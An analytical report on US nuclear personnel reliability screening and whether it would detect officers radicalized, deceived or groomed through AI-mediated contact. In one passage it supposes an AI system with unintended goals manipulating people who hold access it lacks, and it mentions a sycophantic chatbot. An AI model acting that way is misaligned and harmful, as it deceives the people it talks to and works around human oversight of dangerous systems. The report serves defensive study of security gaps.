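# Personnel reliability screening and the manipulation of nuclear officers

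## Nuclear duty, screening and the ways a person can be manipulated

Personnel reliability screening is how a nuclear-armed state decides who may guard, maintain, communicate about or launch its nuclear weapons, and who has to stop. It begins before a person's first nuclear duty, with a review of records, health and character, and continues for as long as the person holds the job. The US armed forces call this process the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). Not every nuclear power follows the American model, according to *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a survey of the dangers staff can pose to nuclear command, control and communications.

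The US Department of Defense wants a nuclear weapon to go off every time the President orders it and never otherwise. Locks, codes and fences help prevent any other detonation, but people hold the keys and read the codes. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017), insiders carried out or helped with nearly all the nuclear thefts and acts of sabotage whose circumstances are known. In 2014 someone inside Belgium's Doel-4 power plant drained the turbine's lubricant and shut the plant for months; three years later the culprit was still unidentified. This record covers only theft and sabotage and omits unexplained cases, so it is a poor basis for predicting what launch crews will do, but it does explain why states scrutinize their own staff.

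Schouten quotes a definition from the US government's National Insider Threat Task Force under which an insider is, roughly, a person with authorized access who causes harm, knowingly or not. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes guidance for civil nuclear facilities, uses the word more broadly. Its *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020) defines an insider as anyone with authorized access who *could* do harm or help with it, which covers practically the whole trusted workforce.

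### Who counts as a nuclear officer

Here, "nuclear officer" means anyone with a job in the process that runs from a warning of attack to a weapon's launch, or who controls the weapons in the meantime. This includes missile launch crews, the crews of submarines and bombers that carry nuclear weapons, and the custodians who control access to the weapons until their release. It includes code handlers, who look after the codes that unlock weapons and the sealed materials that prove an order is genuine, and communicators, who pass orders along. It also covers warning staff, who watch radar and satellite data for signs of an attack and tell commanders what they think they are seeing. The term is loose, since many of these people are enlisted and some are civilians or contractors.

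The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a manual that combines Defense Department rules with the Air Force's own additions, classifies every PRP job as critical or controlled. People in critical positions can directly or indirectly cause a launch, handle launch codes and messages, or have both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed. People in controlled positions may move or guard weapons, or decide who gets near them, without knowing how to alter one undetected. A bomber pilot's position is critical and a crane operator's is controlled. Clerks and cooks in the same unit have no access to weapons and fall outside the program. The Air Force's security forces have separate reliability rules, and the service calls the two sets of rules together the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program (PRAP).

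The manual's table of typical positions does not name warning staff. The nearest entry is a catch-all for people who could damage the command and control system at points where one failure would nearly bring it down, so whether a particular warning post counts would depend on how officials designate it. Warning staff still belong in the group, because a person who misreports an attack can affect a launch decision without touching a weapon.

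### Clearance and certification

A security clearance is a judgment about whether a person can keep secrets. For Air Force personnel, an office of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency makes that judgment. It weighs all the reliable information about a person's life, favorable and unfavorable, to decide whether he or she is "an acceptable security risk" (DCSA, 2021). The whole government uses the same criteria, which are set out in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017).

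A reliability certification is a judgment about whether a person is currently fit for nuclear duty. A certifying official, typically the person's commander, makes this judgment and must have enough personal contact with subordinates to keep judging them. Before certifying anyone, the official checks the clearance, reads the personnel file, receives the results of a medical review and interviews the candidate in person. After certification, commanders, medical staff, supervisors and peers continue to evaluate the person by observing them on and off duty.

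Suppose a missile officer with a valid Top Secret clearance has a tooth pulled and is prescribed a sedating painkiller. He can still keep secrets, but if the drug could cloud his judgment, medical staff must tell the certifying official immediately, and in any case before he next performs nuclear duty. The official then decides whether to suspend him until he finishes the medication. Such suspensions are routine and carry no blame. Decertification, the removal of a certified person from PRP after adverse information, is much more serious.

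A security clearance is necessary for certification but not sufficient. Critical positions require eligibility for Top Secret and controlled positions require eligibility for Secret, and anyone who loses the clearance also loses certification. Failing to win certification does not mean losing the clearance, since the Department of the Air Force notes that the person may still be suitable for other work. *DOD Instruction 5210.42* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018) reproduces the Pentagon's list of qualifying criteria, which includes the clearance along with technical skill, mental alertness, emotional stability and allegiance to the United States.

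Certification depends on somebody nearby noticing a change, so absence is a problem. Certified people who spend more than 60 days on leave or deployment without continuing evaluation have a records check and a new interview before they return to active status.

### The two-person rule

Certification depends on a judgment about one person, and the two-person rule limits the damage if that judgment is wrong. Under the rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to complete a critical step alone. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* has the same aim for nuclear explosives in the department's care.

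Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present for any task. Each person needs PRP certification, safety training, an assignment to that particular task and the ability to spot a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification, whose background investigations are still open, cannot make up a team. Even the opportunity for one person in the zone to tamper counts as a violation. Engineers can also build the two-person rule into hardware. The crew of a Titan II, an American Cold War missile, had to turn two keys at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to work both (Wellerstein, *Two-man rule*, 2018).

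One exception is an emergency that threatens people or the weapon. Another follows from the 2013 instruction, which barred interim-certified pilots from flying single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. This implies that a fully certified pilot could fly one alone, and screening matters much more for a pilot who does.

The two-person rule also depends on the second person being competent, alert and willing to speak up. The IAEA wants both members to have a clear view of each other and of the material, and enough skill to recognize an incorrect procedure. It regards the rule as effective only while the pair stay alert, and because long friendship leads to complacency, it advises managers to rotate the teams. Schouten counts colleagues' reluctance to report one another among the major obstacles to catching insiders.

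For manipulation, the most important assumption behind the two-person rule is that a harmful act will look wrong to a trained observer. Tampering does, but an officer who follows the correct procedure because of a false report gives his partner nothing to object to, and a partner who has read the same report will help him. The rule also does not cover conversations outside no-lone zones, such as when a crew member mentions a patrol date to a confidant at home.

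### Four routes

Most typologies of insiders sort people who mean harm. One by Hegghammer and Dæhli, which Schouten summarizes, covers terrorist operations. A group may plant a member in an organization (insertion) or approach someone who already works there (recruitment). An employee may also approach the group (outreach) or take up the cause and act alone (autonomous action). In all four cases, the insider knows what he or she is doing. The IAEA also describes the *unwitting* insider, whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge, for example through a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted sender. Insiders are witting or unwitting depending on whether they know whom, or what purpose, they are serving.

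To judge a safeguard against manipulation it is more useful to sort cases by what happens to the person.

A recruited person knowingly serves another party for money, out of conviction or under threat. For example, a technician at a missile base might copy maintenance records for a foreign intelligence service that is paying off his debts.

In radicalization, a person gradually adopts beliefs that justify harmful action. For example, a launch officer might come to believe that her government is illegitimate and that she has a duty to disobey its lawful orders.

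A deceived person stays loyal but is misinformed. For example, a warning officer gets false information from a source he trusts and confirms a report of an attack that is not happening.

Grooming is building a person's trust and dependence to obtain something from them later. For example, a submarine communicator might confide every week in an online friend who has so far asked for nothing.

These routes will overlap in real cases. Grooming is often the early part of a recruitment, and a radicalized officer may go looking for a group to serve. It is still useful to distinguish the routes because they leave different traces at different times. The recruited technician has a secret to hide from the first day, whereas the communicator believes she has made a friend, so at first she has nothing to hide.

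All four can begin long after a person has passed the entry checks. Schouten cites several studies suggesting that insiders who form their motive on the job outnumber those who arrive with it, and concludes that, if so, screening alone will have limited long-term value, however rigorous it is. This is the argument for continuing evaluation, which makes the people who see the officer from day to day responsible for noticing changes.

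### What screening would have to notice

Each of these routes is older than computers, but the trusted voice may now belong to a machine. AI-mediated contact is conversation with an AI system, whether or not the person knows it is one. Attempts to manipulate an officer through such contact could come from two sources.

A foreign intelligence service or an extremist movement might manipulate officers by having a language model write messages from an invented friend. It could then keep up many more such friendships than its staff could manage by hand. The adversary and the motive are familiar, and AI only reduces the labor.

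The other, more speculative possibility is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, acquired in training, and tries to influence people who have access it lacks. The habits security services formed against human spies would be poorly suited to this, because there might be no foreign government behind the contact, no payment and no handler to identify. A chatbot that simply agrees with whatever a lonely user tells it fits neither description, although the result might look much the same to the officer's colleagues.

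Would the screening that nuclear-armed states apply to their nuclear officers detect an officer who is being slowly radicalized, deceived or groomed through contact with an AI system, and do so before that officer next has the chance to do harm? Under a program like PRP, the officer would have to show some outward sign, and somebody would have to see it, understand it and report it to the certifying official, who would have to act before the officer's next shift.

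There is some reason to expect warning signs from insiders who intend harm. Schouten cites a study by Keeney and colleagues of 49 sabotage cases, in 97 percent of which managers or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior beforehand. The figure calls for some caution because the cases involved computer sabotage in critical infrastructure. The researchers also started with people who had already committed sabotage, so the figure doesn't show how many colleagues behaved just as oddly and did no harm. Still, it suggests that the usual failure with deliberate insiders is that nobody reports the signs or acts on them.

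A deceived officer may break the sequence at its first step. He has no debts, drug problem or grievance, passes the medical review, and truthfully says in the interview that he is loyal. PRP also requires certified people to report anything that might affect their own reliability, and he would do so if he knew there was something to report. Radicalization and grooming fall somewhere in between because they may produce visible signs. A change of beliefs may come out in talk at work, and growing dependence on an online confidant may affect sleep, mood or contact with friends, but someone has to be close enough to notice these signs and think them worth mentioning.

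## What the US rules test for

A colleague who notices a change in an officer must decide whether to report it, and the certifying official must decide whether it matters. In the US armed forces, both work from a Pentagon list of concerns, mainly alcohol, drugs, debt, crime, illness and careless handling of classified information.

### The rules and their history

The Personnel Reliability Program dates from the Cold War. The Pentagon has reissued the rules repeatedly but kept the basic method, in which a commander judges each person and continues to monitor them. In a May 1993 directive, the Department of Defense (1993) told its components to choose only the most reliable people for nuclear duty. It added that refusing or revoking a certification is neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. The current rules keep that provision almost word for word, and it should make people a little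 more willing to report a friend.

The Department of Defense sets its screening policy in a short instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), which presents screening as protection against insiders. Its definition of reliability covers a person's character, emotional stability and competence, and also requires "unquestioned loyalty and allegiance" to the country. The procedures still come from a manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which in January 2015 replaced the *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Regulation* (2006). That regulation had replaced a version from January 2001.

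The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has not replaced either document. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, in a copy from July 2026, lists the 2015 manual with a fourth change dated May 2022. *DoW Issuances*, in a copy from September 2026, lists the 2016 instruction, last changed in 2019. The 2022 change only updated references and office names. The Pentagon therefore settled the list of suitability factors before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

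The Air Force manual of April 2024 reprints the Pentagon's text with the service's own additions. The Navy has a separate instruction from 2019. The Navy's July 2025 update to its program concerned drug testing and cited an October 2024 Pentagon memorandum on the same subject (Department of the Navy, 2025).

If a NATO country's troops have access to US nuclear weapons, a Pentagon official must make sure that the country runs a reliability program equivalent to the American one.

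### From nomination to certification

In the Air Force, screening starts before a person leaves the old job. A cell at the service's personnel center, or the person's current commander, checks the records against the standards used for formal certification, normally within 60 days of the assignment notice. The cell can turn down junior officers and most enlisted people without consulting their prospective commander. Formal certification follows at the new unit.

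PRP has no investigators of its own. The certifying official uses the government's existing security clearance investigation, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Certified people fill in a new security questionnaire every five years, and the government runs automated record checks, called continuous vetting, in between. If the investigation for a critical position is still open, the official can grant an interim certification after reviewing the questionnaire and accepting the risk. The Air Force does not allow interim certification for controlled positions.

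Next, a specially trained clinician, called the "competent medical authority", reviews the candidate's medical, mental health and dental records and decides which details bear on reliability. If the records don't contain enough information, the clinician examines the candidate and may bring in a mental health specialist. The procedure does not include a psychological test for every candidate.

The certifying official considers the personnel file, any other official records, and what people at the base know about the candidate's conduct. The interview must be separate from the routine welcome briefing. Most of its required content informs the candidate about why the job matters, what the standards are, and the duty to report one's own problems and those of colleagues. The official also uses the interview to judge suitability, but the rules require no specific questions, including any about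 online contacts.

A first-time candidate takes a drug test within 30 duty days before or after certification. People in certain command and control positions also face random polygraph examinations limited to counterintelligence questions. The polygraph's accuracy is disputed.

The certifying official makes the decision, and must weigh the whole person and reach "an overall common sense judgment". Besides alertness, stability and loyalty, the candidate must show adaptability and a positive attitude toward nuclear duty, but the official does not score these qualities.

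### Observation, suspension and removal

After certification, the official must observe each person frequently and consistently. Because one official cannot see everything, the Pentagon requires all the observations together, including those made by peers, to be detailed enough for a thorough evaluation. The Air Force's criminal investigators also pass on findings from their cases.

Certified people have a general duty to report their own problems, which covers mental health treatment off base or by video. They must also report another member of the program who appears to be involved in behavior or circumstances that may affect reliability. Anyone who fails to report may put their own certification in doubt.

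These duties are broad, but it is not always clear when they apply. Suppose a launch officer talks with a chatbot every night about her failing marriage. She is not receiving treatment from anyone, so the treatment rule does not obviously apply. The general duty would apply only if she thought the conversations could affect her reliability.

Certified people also agree to let the official and the medical authority review information about their lives on and off duty. The Pentagon gives medical, mental health, police and employment records and credit reports as examples. These examples don't include private correspondence, and a long conversation with a chatbot would appear in such records only if it led to something else, such as a debt or a doctor's visit.

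When nobody regularly sees a person at work, the certifying official must submit a specific plan to make up for the lack of observation. A general or civilian equivalent must approve the plan, and the Pentagon reviews these exceptions each year. The official can use extra interviews, record checks, drug tests and calls to a reservist's civilian employer. Air Force reservists and Guard members who go more than 75 days without nuclear duty or training must pass a new records check and interview before they return.

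An official who doubts a person's reliability can suspend them immediately without starting a decertification. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a total of one year. In the Air Force, the local security office checks whether the case should also go to the insider threat program or to the people who run continuous vetting. If the problem still affects reliability, the official must complete the decertification by the end of that year.

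Decertification requires two officials. The certifying official gives the person written reasons within 15 working days of the decision, and a higher-ranking reviewing official rules on the case within another 15. If the reviewing official agrees, the removal goes on the person's permanent record. If not, the Air Force destroys the form and the case file. Destroying them protects an innocent officer's record, but a later commander with similar doubts about the same officer won't find the earlier case.

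Decertified people can ask for reinstatement once the cause is gone. In the Air Force, a headquarters office decides, and a successful applicant goes through the initial screening again. People who lost certification over an alcohol disorder must first complete intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation.

### The nine suitability factors

The official uses the same nine suitability factors for all these decisions. For most of the factors, the Pentagon lists both warning signs and mitigating circumstances.

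- Personal conduct covers dishonesty, rule-breaking and poor judgment. It also covers secrets that could expose a person to blackmail.
- Emotional, mental and personality disorders include diagnoses that may affect reliability, and also poor attitude or lack of motivation. Suspected suicidal behavior brings immediate suspension.
- Financial considerations include unpaid debts, fraud and unexplained wealth.
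- Criminal conduct covers credible allegations as well as convictions.
- Substance or drug misuse includes misuse of prescription medicine.
- Alcohol use disorder and alcohol-related incidents bring at least a suspension.
- Sexual harassment and assault form a single factor.
- Security violations include unauthorized disclosure of classified information.
- Misuse of information technology means such things as breaking into a system or connecting unauthorized equipment or software.

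A tenth section of the list sets out seven conditions that require the certifying official to disqualify a person, five of which concern alcohol or drugs. Six come from the Pentagon: failing or refusing treatment for an alcohol disorder, involvement in the drug trade, ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks, a severe substance use disorder, revocation of the security clearance, and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person. The Department of the Air Force adds a positive drug test that an investigation has substantiated.

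The rules count good intentions in a person's favor throughout. They treat it as mitigating if a security violation was inadvertent or if misuse of a computer system was unintentional. This is fair and usually sensible, since people can learn from honest mistakes. It is less reassuring if someone else arranged the mistake. An officer who pastes a restricted document into a chat because a trusted friend asked for help has committed an unintentional violation, but the friend may ask again.

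The factor on computer systems protects those systems from users who break the rules, so it does not cover ordinary use of a chatbot at home. An officer who follows the rules on his own phone raises no concern under this factor, regardless of what he reads on it.

### Guards, energy workers and clearance holders

Most Air Force security forces fall outside PRP even when they guard nuclear weapons. The Pentagon lets each military service write its own reliability rules for guards, provided they meet the same essential elements. The Air Force uses its Arming and Use of Force rules, which also govern who may carry a weapon. It describes the arming program and PRP as functionally the same but administratively different. It does not explain the split, but a likely reason is convenience, because guards need a reliability check to carry a gun anyway and one set of rules can serve both purposes.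 Both programs belong to PRAP, and the same office on each base administers them.

Both must satisfy nine elements in the 2016 instruction, including citizenship, a clearance, a medical evaluation, a personal interview and continuous evaluation. Navy and Marine Corps guards, and the Army's guards for special nuclear material, remain in PRP, usually in controlled positions.

The Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the warheads, runs the Human Reliability Program (HRP) for people with access to nuclear explosives, certain nuclear materials and related facilities and programs. Its rules are in 10 CFR Part 712. HRP resembles PRP, but employees must requalify every year through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation, a management evaluation and a security review. Supervisors must also report signs that are closer to what grooming might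 produce, such as unusual stress, moodiness or a significant change in behavior. These are still signs of visible distress, and someone who feels happier because of a new confidant might show none of them.

The security clearance rules come closest to naming manipulation. The Security Executive Agent's guidelines have sections on allegiance and foreign influence. Under the allegiance guideline, adjudicators look for involvement in sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition. They also look for association or sympathy with people who commit such acts, or who use force or other illegal means to influence the government. This is much more specific than the PRP criterion, which requires allegiance but doesn't describe a lack of it.

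The allegiance guideline also treats it as mitigating if a person did not know a group's unlawful aims and cut ties on learning of them, or was involved only briefly and out of curiosity.

The foreign influence guideline covers ties that might lead a person to help a foreign interest, including ties that make the person open to manipulation. Its warning signs include indications that representatives or nationals of a foreign country are trying to make someone more vulnerable to future exploitation, which describes grooming fairly well. But the guideline depends on a foreign connection. An officer whose confidant claims to be a nurse in Ohio has, as far as she knows, no foreign contact to report, and manipulation by a domestic extremist movement or an AI system with its own aims might involve no foreigner.

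Revoking a person's clearance automatically removes them from PRP, but the process is slow because adjudicators at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency must first receive the information and judge it. A certifying official who hears the same information can suspend the person that day.

### The four routes against the rules

The table below lists the clauses that could apply to recruitment, radicalization, deception and grooming. The entries on visible signs are judgments about which signs each route would probably produce.

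| Route | Clause that could apply | Who would have to notice | What would be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Unexplained wealth or debt; concealment that makes a person open to exploitation; witting association with criminals; deliberate security violations | Supervisors, coworkers, record checkers, polygraph examiners in some positions | Money, secret meetings or messages, odd handling of documents |
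| Radicalization | PRP allegiance criterion; positive attitude toward nuclear duty; clearance guideline on allegiance; loss of confidence | Peers and supervisors, and family if they speak up | Talk at work, open hostility to the government, new associates, reluctance to do the job |
| Deception | Loss of confidence, once the official learns of it; security or computer factors if the person breaks a rule | Someone who knows that the information is false | Often nothing before the harmful act |
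| Grooming | Concealment that makes a person open to exploitation; clearance guideline on foreign influence; loss of confidence | The officer, close friends, family, possibly medical staff | Secrecy about a relationship, lost sleep, withdrawal from friends, or only a better mood |

The rules fit recruitment best because they cover unexplained money and concealment. The concealment clause covers secrets that could make a person vulnerable to "coercion, exploitation, or duties" (the last word is surely a misprint for "duress"). The Pentagon's examples are activities that would damage a person's standing if others knew. The clause would cover a submarine communicator who had sent intimate pictures to an online friend. It probably would not cover her if she had only complained to him about her captain, although he would have learned something useful about her.

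The clause on criminal associates requires the association to be "known or witting". The officer must know that the other person is involved in crime, so the clause doesn't cover an officer deceived by a convincing fake persona. It is also doubtful whether a conversation with an AI system could count as association with a "person". The Pentagon had good reason to include the "witting" requirement, because without it an officer could lose certification when a neighbor turned out to be a drug dealer.

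The allegiance criterion clearly applies to radicalization, but nobody has translated it into PRP warning signs. The program gives examples of what to look for with debt and drinking, but mentions allegiance only briefly in a list of personal qualities. A certifying official has to borrow from the clearance guidelines or rely on common sense. Reluctance to perform nuclear duty would be easier to spot, but it could equally indicate a conscientious objector, and an extremist who wanted access to the weapons would have good reason to seem eager.

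Deception and radicalization are also missing from the statistics. Each year the military services report their decertifications to the Pentagon under nine headings. Eight match suitability factors, and the ninth, disqualifying medical conditions, replaces computer misuse. No heading covers extremist belief, foreign contact or being deceived. The Air Force's more detailed codes include an "other" category, but if several causes apply, staff must record the one that comes first in a fixed order. Drugs and alcohol come at the top, and personal conduct, which includes loss of confidence, comes sixth of eight. If an officer joined an extremist group and also failed a drug test, staff would therefore record drugs as the cause. A Pentagon office analyzes the reports for trends, but it could not detect a rise in manipulation from these headings alone.

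A defender of the program could reasonably reply that the Pentagon never meant the nine factors to be a complete list. The official may consider any "reliable, unfavorable information", the first entry under personal conduct, and can lose confidence in an officer without a crime, a diagnosis or proof of disloyalty. Suppose a commander learns that a launch officer, after months of conversation with a chatbot, has come to believe his superiors are plotting against the country. The commander can suspend him before the next shift, without anyone having to decide whether this was radicalization, illness or gullibility. The commander's judgment can also cover new kinds of manipulation, whereas a list of every kind would soon be out of date.

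That discretion has limits. The Air Force warns that PRP is not a tool for removing people solely to avoid risk, so an official needs more than unease about an officer's online habits. The officer can request reconsideration, and the reviewing official may disagree with the original decision. These reasonable protections would matter most when the evidence was thin, as it would be when someone had just started grooming an officer. Even so, the power to suspend is wide enough for any case in which the official knows the facts.

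The weak point is therefore noticing manipulation. The list matters because colleagues, who are not experts in manipulation, use it to decide what to report. A sergeant who smells alcohol on a launch officer knows to report it, but if the officer mentions that he has stopped seeing his friends because an online companion understands him better, the sergeant may just feel sorry for him. The required training covers the purpose of the program, people's roles, certification, continuing evaluation, removal and medical privacy. Instructors could discuss manipulation under continuing evaluation, but the minimum requirements don't include it.

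The Pentagon would have to make any formal change to the factors, because it forbids the services to add their own PRP requirements. A new factor on manipulation could prompt more colleagues to speak up about a radicalized or groomed officer, though it would also lead to some reports about harmless friendships. It would do much less about deception, because a supervisor would have to know that a report was false before he could see anything wrong with a warning officer who believed it.

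## Removal records and surveys of missile crews

PRP's removal records show what kinds of trouble commanders and colleagues have noticed, but the most detailed figures are decades old. Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, compiled them from the Pentagon's annual reports on the program. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, Abrams (1986) counted 51,199 decertifications between 1975 and 1984, when an average of about 112,000 people were certified each year. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) continues the count to 1990. The table gives every third year.

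| Year | People in PRP | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program shrank by nearly half over the period, probably because the military had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and replaced some guards with automated security systems. The share of people removed each year was 4 to 5 percent until 1983 and fell to around 3 percent by the end of the decade. Abrams estimated in his first paper that, at the earlier rate, about 18 percent of people who served for four years would lose their certification.

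He thought the rate had fallen mainly because of the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981, and he found no evidence that laxer monitoring had caused the decline. Removals for drug abuse fell considerably, while removals for alcohol abuse rose. Drug abuse was still the most common reason for removal over the whole period.

| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
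|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, convictions, contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 11% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The counts by year and by reason each add up to 66,133, although Abrams gives a total of 66,503. Like the current headings, the reasons in these counts would not reveal a case of manipulation, which officials could have recorded under traits or attitude.

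The 1990 count doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. The 1,900 are everyone the services removed during the year, including people who were careless or unmotivated but sane. The count also leaves out anyone who escaped notice. In his first paper, Abrams made the more defensible suggestion that commanders might be catching only "the most blatantly unstable or unlucky".

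The number of people removed for drug use depends partly on which drugs the tests can detect. Lloyd Dumas, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, pointed out that the military could cheaply screen urine for marijuana, opiates and amphetamines but had no cost-effective mass test for LSD, which was also easy to hide. According to Dumas (2001), in *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High*, the use of hallucinogens in the armed forces may have increased while drug use overall fell, perhaps because of the testing. If he was right, a falling removal rate partly reflected people switching to a drug the tests couldn't detect.

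The figures for later years are partial. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), an audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, reports that the services had 10,603 people in PRP at the end of 2016. It also describes an Air Force review early that year of 3,167 security forces members who had lost PRP certification or failed to get it. The Air Force made 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, eligible again. The other 539 had to retrain for a different job or leave the service.

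Some people in this position had recovered from a medical problem. Others had been removed under a condition that the Pentagon later dropped from the program, such as GAO's example of poor job performance after hypnosis. The Air Force was short of qualified guards, which may have made the reviewers more lenient. Still, the result suggests that many removals were not lasting judgments that someone was dangerous.

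### The Bangor cases

Abrams's second paper opens with four men whom the Navy had certified, all linked to the Bangor Submarine Base in Washington State. At the base, 1,024 of about 5,000 servicemen were in PRP and responsible for some 1,700 nuclear weapons.

In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine killed himself while on guard duty at the base's weapons facility. For several weeks he had talked about suicide, injured himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Abrams writes that the Marine would have been decertified if his coworkers had reported this behavior, but they didn't.

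That July a technician on the submarine *Alaska*, one of the crew members who would carry out an order to fire its 24 missiles, murdered an elderly couple in their home. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no fault in its screening of him. In August police arrested a Navy commander, by then head of a reserve unit in Oregon, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death.

In January 1990 a 23-year-old technician on the submarine *Michigan* shot two crewmates dead. He then killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another gun, and afterwards killed himself. Navy investigators learned that people had known him to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, and that nobody had told his superiors. (A lawyer hired by his family disputed the official account and said that he too was a murder victim.)

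Abrams chose Bangor because the cases had made the news, so they can't show how common such failures were, but they do show two kinds. With the technician on the *Alaska*, there may have been nothing for anyone to find. With the Marine and the technician on the *Michigan*, people nearby had seen alarming behavior and kept it to themselves. That behavior was far stranger than anything an officer would be likely to do in the first months of grooming. Shipmates who will not report a man who says he is an assassin seem unlikely to report one who has become unusually attached to a friend online.

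Abrams blamed inertia, camaraderie and peer pressure for such silences. Commanders also had reason to keep quiet because they needed the staff. In 1969 an Air Force major admitted that he had kept three guards on nuclear duty despite knowing of their psychiatric problems, because he was short of men. Congressional investigators reported in 1982 that an Army company commander at a nuclear missile site had for three months ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program, knowing that he was unlikely to get replacements for PRP staff.

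The same investigators described an Army missile battalion in which a husband and wife sold marijuana and said that 125 others in the unit used it. Of those, 23 were in PRP, and they stayed in it because the Army lacked hard evidence for denying their clearances. The certifying official has wide power to act on a loss of confidence, but in this 1982 case the 23 kept their jobs even though the official had a specific accusation of illegal drug use that a laboratory could confirm. An accusation that somebody was being manipulated would usually be much weaker.

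### Too much paperwork

Abrams thought the program was too loose. He wanted a doctor to examine every candidate, standard psychological tests, and regular evaluations by outside psychiatrists. By the 2010s, though, the usual complaint was that PRP had become a burden on the units it was supposed to protect.

A nuclear task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, visited the Air Force's nuclear units between August and December 2012 under the retired general Larry Welch. *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) describes the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) as "critically important" but "mired in bureaucratic excesses". Many officers and enlisted people saw it mainly as a record-keeping exercise that tolerated no mistakes.

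According to the task force, inspectors at one base recorded a major finding because the red stickers on the files measured 1.5 inches instead of the required 2. Anyone who had a dental checkup off base was automatically suspended until medical staff cleared them, which could take three to five days even when nothing was wrong. Recertification interviews could cover events as far back as early high school, although the investigation for an initial Top Secret clearance covered only the previous ten years.

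Each suspension and failed certification meant longer hours for everyone else. The task force estimated that PRP left nuclear units with 10 to 15 percent fewer staff than they appeared to have. In one year, an Air Force maintenance unit in Europe received twenty people it could not certify, largely because their previous commanders didn't understand the program.

For manipulation, the most serious of these criticisms is that inspectors concentrated on medical files and largely ignored other evidence of reliability, such as job performance. Signs of grooming or radicalization are more likely to reach a supervisor than a medical file, yet the task force found that the program had conveyed to supervisors that the Air Force did not trust their judgment. Many airmen also saw PRP as a threat to their careers. An airman who expects one admission to be held against him for years has little reason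 to tell his commander that an online relationship has gone wrong.

Air Force leaders largely accepted the criticism. In June 2013 Major General Garrett Harencak, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Staff, called the program "overly bureaucratic". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he blamed units for adding layers of oversight because they were so keen to pass inspections. In February 2014 the Air Force announced that it had rewritten its manual to remove requirements added by individual bases and make the standards clearer.

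According to the announcement, Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, base staff spent nearly 38,000 hours in 2012 running PRP for more than 12,000 people. That is roughly three hours per person per year, which does not sound like much for people who handle nuclear weapons. The figure presumably leaves out the days that suspended people spent away from their jobs, which seem to have caused more of the resentment. As an example of what the paperwork was for, a colonel explained that someone in an ordinary job might not have to tell the commander about a pending divorce, but someone in PRP did. A rule like that could prompt a commander to check on an officer just when he was lonely and easy to befriend.

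The Pentagon made more changes after two reviews of its nuclear forces in 2014. The reviewers agreed that the reliability programs were too complex, and that frequent, intrusive inspections led units to prepare for inspectors when they should have been assessing people's reliability. According to GAO, the Joint Staff then told inspectors to spend less time on records and more on testing what staff knew and discussing hypothetical cases with them. The Pentagon also stopped requiring commanders to temporarily decertify people as soon as they received damaging information about them.

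According to GAO, the Air Force moved its guards out of PRP because reviewers considered it redundant to hold them to two sets of reliability standards. Air Force officials also said that few guards met both, which left nuclear bases short of guards. By the end of 2016 the service had 5,919 people in PRP and 36,464 security forces personnel under its arming rules. The Air Force still aims to simplify the program, and says it revised the current manual so that certifying officials could make their decisions more efficiently.

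The reforms probably didn't make manipulation much harder to detect, because the paperwork they cut was unlikely to reveal it. Discussing hypothetical cases could even help if one of them involved a manipulated officer. It is unclear whether supervisors now spend the time they saved watching their people more closely. When GAO reported, the Air Force had not yet assessed the effects of the new rules for guards.

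### The exam cheating at Malmstrom

In early 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile base in Montana, had cheated on their proficiency exams. Investigators had discovered the cheating during an inquiry into drugs.

A Defense Science Board task force had examined the same nuclear units little more than a year before. It called them "thoroughly professional" and disciplined, which encouraged Air Force leaders. In *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013*, Burns (2014) compared that verdict with the cheating scandal. The comparison is a little unfair to the task force, which had also warned about a "zeal for perfection" in the units. It had identified the pressure on officers but did not find that some were cheating because of it.

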